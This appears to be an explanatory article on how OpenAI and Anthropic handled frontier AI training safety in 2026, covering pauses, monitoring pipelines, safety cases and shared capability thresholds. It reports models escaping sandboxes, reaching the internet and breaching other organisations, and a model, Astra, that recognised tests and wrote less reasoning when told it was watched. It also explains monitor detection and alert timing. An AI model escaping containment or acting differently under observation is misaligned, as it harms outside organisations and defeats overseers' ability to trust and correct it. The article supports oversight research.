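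By 23 October, OpenAI was writing about resuming frontier training, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had used its strongest models to attack its own defences, and it reported findings on escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks meant to be isolated.

Anthropic also paused some work that summer, and like OpenAI it did so after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

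Anthropic's next delay came on 30 November, when it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic won't use the model for research on making later models more capable, which gives analysts two weeks to find a problem before the model can affect its successors.

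### Alerts, automatic stops and their cost

OpenAI's August measures included monitoring all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as its model Sol uses tools. Fast detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

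The slower stage is needed because real break-out attempts are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 sessions include one, and that the fast detectors catch all 10 but wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of the rest. That makes about 500 false alarms, or 50 for every real attempt. Staff would need 250 hours to spend half an hour on each false alarm. If the automated investigators could correctly dismiss 98 per cent of them, staff would have about 10 false alarms left to check.

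OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default, because the teams don't have to prove danger before they stop a run. But if both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for an hour.

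By November, OpenAI had shortened part of this. Work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In research, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The automatic stop probably matters more than the faster manual one, because people could have spent most of the hour deciding whether to order a stop.

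OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation used for monitored inference, in which a model produces its output. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* repeats the estimate but doesn't test it. Training also uses computation to adjust the model's weights, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the computation for a whole run. If monitored inference made up 60 per cent of a run's computation, monitoring would add 12 per cent to the total. OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between types of work.

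The pauses and the rebuilt research systems cost more, though OpenAI did not say how much. In August it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it said the September pause had hurt its competitive position.

### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The guidelines' three parts cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

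According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, addressing the causes of bad behaviour means that both people and AI agents should review the training data, and that graders, which score the model's work, should penalise attempts to cheat. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model might then earn rewards for reasoning that looks harmless and learn to hide its plans from monitors.

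Developers should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, and close the gaps they find. They should store records of agents' actions where nobody can later overwrite them. When monitors detect a serious problem, the system should alert someone on call and automatically pause the run.

For operations, thezvi's outline lists dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people assume that a project has already failed and explain how. This is close to STPA's search for loss scenarios. A pre-mortem gives a doubtful engineer a recognised way to object before the run continues. But participants have no control structure to work through, so the results depend more on what they happen to imagine.

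The run also needs approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If all three must agree, any one can stop the run. All three work for the company, and thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff so that the decision isn't left to one level of management.

Training changes the model, so a finding made during a run can invalidate the safety case. For example, leaders might approve a run partly because the model behaves well in tests and recognises only 5 per cent of them as tests. If it recognises 30 per cent three weeks later, its good behaviour is weaker evidence, because it may be behaving well only when it thinks someone is checking. The team would have to pause, redo that part of the safety case and perhaps return to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's guidelines include pausing, the ability to roll a model back, and blocking thresholds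 for how often a model recognises tests.

Test recognition was already a serious problem in Astra. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A blocking threshold is useful only if the company follows it when a release is due.

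After an incident, investigators should look for its root cause, examine how the company detected it, and publish an account. thezvi objects that the guidelines don't count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Those attempts may warn of a problem before anyone is harmed, and the EU's Code of Practice already treats near misses as possible grounds for a new assessment.

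### The criticism from York

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York are more critical of the gap. They wrote before OpenAI's guidelines appeared, and they criticise earlier research on frontier safety cases. They point out that this research justifies safety cases by their record in industries such as aviation. That record gives AI developers no reason to expect similar results unless they also adopt the methods behind it.

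The York researchers' main complaint is that much of the research on frontier AI starts the safety case too late. It focuses on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and relies on tests in which the model did nothing dangerous. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. The researchers give the example of aircraft engines. Testers fire birds at an engine before approving it, but it is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design.

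They also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one published template, a claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. If the system fails a hacking test, a reader can't tell whether the result rules out the danger or only shows that the tester wrote a poor request. The researchers warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision already made.

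Some of the earlier work is broader than this criticism suggests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers decisions to develop a system as well as decisions to deploy it, and counts design and training as part of development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it briefly discusses the rest of a system's life, but find little detail there or in later work.

OpenAI's guidelines address part of the complaint, because they cover decisions about data, rewards and containment while the model is still in training. But they apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out use by employees and customers. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing safety cases in this way, since choices at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, if a model learns in training to hide its reasoning, the monitors that later protect its users will work less well.

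The alternative from York is *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and other researchers. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy. An integrated one connects the technical evidence with the people and organisations involved. A grounded one follows established principles of safety engineering, including attention to the setting and more effort where the risk is greater. The researchers apply the argument to whole systems, whether the AI inside has one narrow function or is a frontier model.

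For a training run at OpenAI, such an argument would have to cover the network, the staff who answer alerts and the outside companies whose computers an agent might reach. Good scores on behavioural tests would not be enough. Nobody can list every ability a model will gain during training, so the York approach doesn't remove the difficulty that OpenAI describes. But engineers can still identify what a model is connected to and who can disconnect it. Because frontier models are new, uncertain evidence about their behaviour is therefore easier to excuse than an incomplete analysis of the laboratory around them.

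### Reviews at three stages

On 18 November, OpenAI described how the checks work together across research, use by employees and release to customers. Before a model moves from one stage to the next, OpenAI holds a safety review to assess whether the combined safeguards are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

| Stage | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes, no live internet access, and monitoring |
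| Use by employees | More reliance on the model's trained behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system, with monitoring wherever it uses tools |
| Release to customers | The same kinds of safeguard, with monitoring in most settings |

Early in training, nobody has much evidence that the model will behave well, so OpenAI limits what it can reach. Later, the model needs access to real files and websites to be useful, and its behaviour matters more. In September, Lehane (2026) explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra also had to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before more employees could use it.

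In research, OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This retests containment as the models improve, but it depends on the models being able and willing to find important weaknesses.

The reviews are mainly internal. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the Preparedness Framework, management can reject the group's recommendations.

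### Shared checks at capability thresholds

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The limits could change as safety methods improved.

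OpenAI wants the first check to focus on whether people can monitor a model, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. It suggests using perplexity along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) gives the fullest account of this choice.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th token that actually appeared, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

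exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

Developers can calculate perplexity as early as effective compute, but the measure has similar weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its scores over time, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A threshold based on the base model's perplexity also couldn't distinguish GPT-6.1 Astra from a better-behaved successor trained from the same base.

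*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first threshold's value or the evidence needed to pass. OpenAI also hasn't settled who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Without those details, two companies could accept the same rule and apply it very differently.

### How far this is continuous hazard analysis

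Much of what OpenAI now repeats is testing and monitoring. The table shows what starts each activity and who judges the result.

| Activity | Trigger | Who checks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of tool use | Continuous | Automated systems, then OpenAI's staff | In use |
| Attacks on containment | Continuous | OpenAI's models and staff | In use |
| Safety review | Move to a new stage | OpenAI, with board oversight | In use |
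| Training safety case | Before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues | Three company leaders | Introduced, but the framework is unfinished |
| Shared checks | Each capability threshold | Not decided | Proposed |

Continuous monitoring can show that a known safeguard has failed. A hazard analysis should also reveal which safeguards are missing, and OpenAI's published measures do less to identify those. Its monitors look for a chosen set of problems: unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The pre-mortems could add to that set, but OpenAI does not describe a systematic search for hazards there either.

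Such a search might begin with the people who run the tests. One unsafe control action would be starting an evaluation while the model can reach a computer outside the company. The analyst would then ask what could make staff believe the model was isolated when it wasn't, such as a shared service nobody had included in the sandbox's design. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services in August, after the attack. Repeating the search whenever engineers connected a new service would give them a chance to find the next vulnerable service before a model did.

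Outsiders also have little opportunity to correct the company's judgement. In September, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). Evaluators with that access could check a training safety case against the network and alerts it describes. They would have more influence if one of them could also delay a run, which OpenAI's guidelines allow only its own leaders to do.
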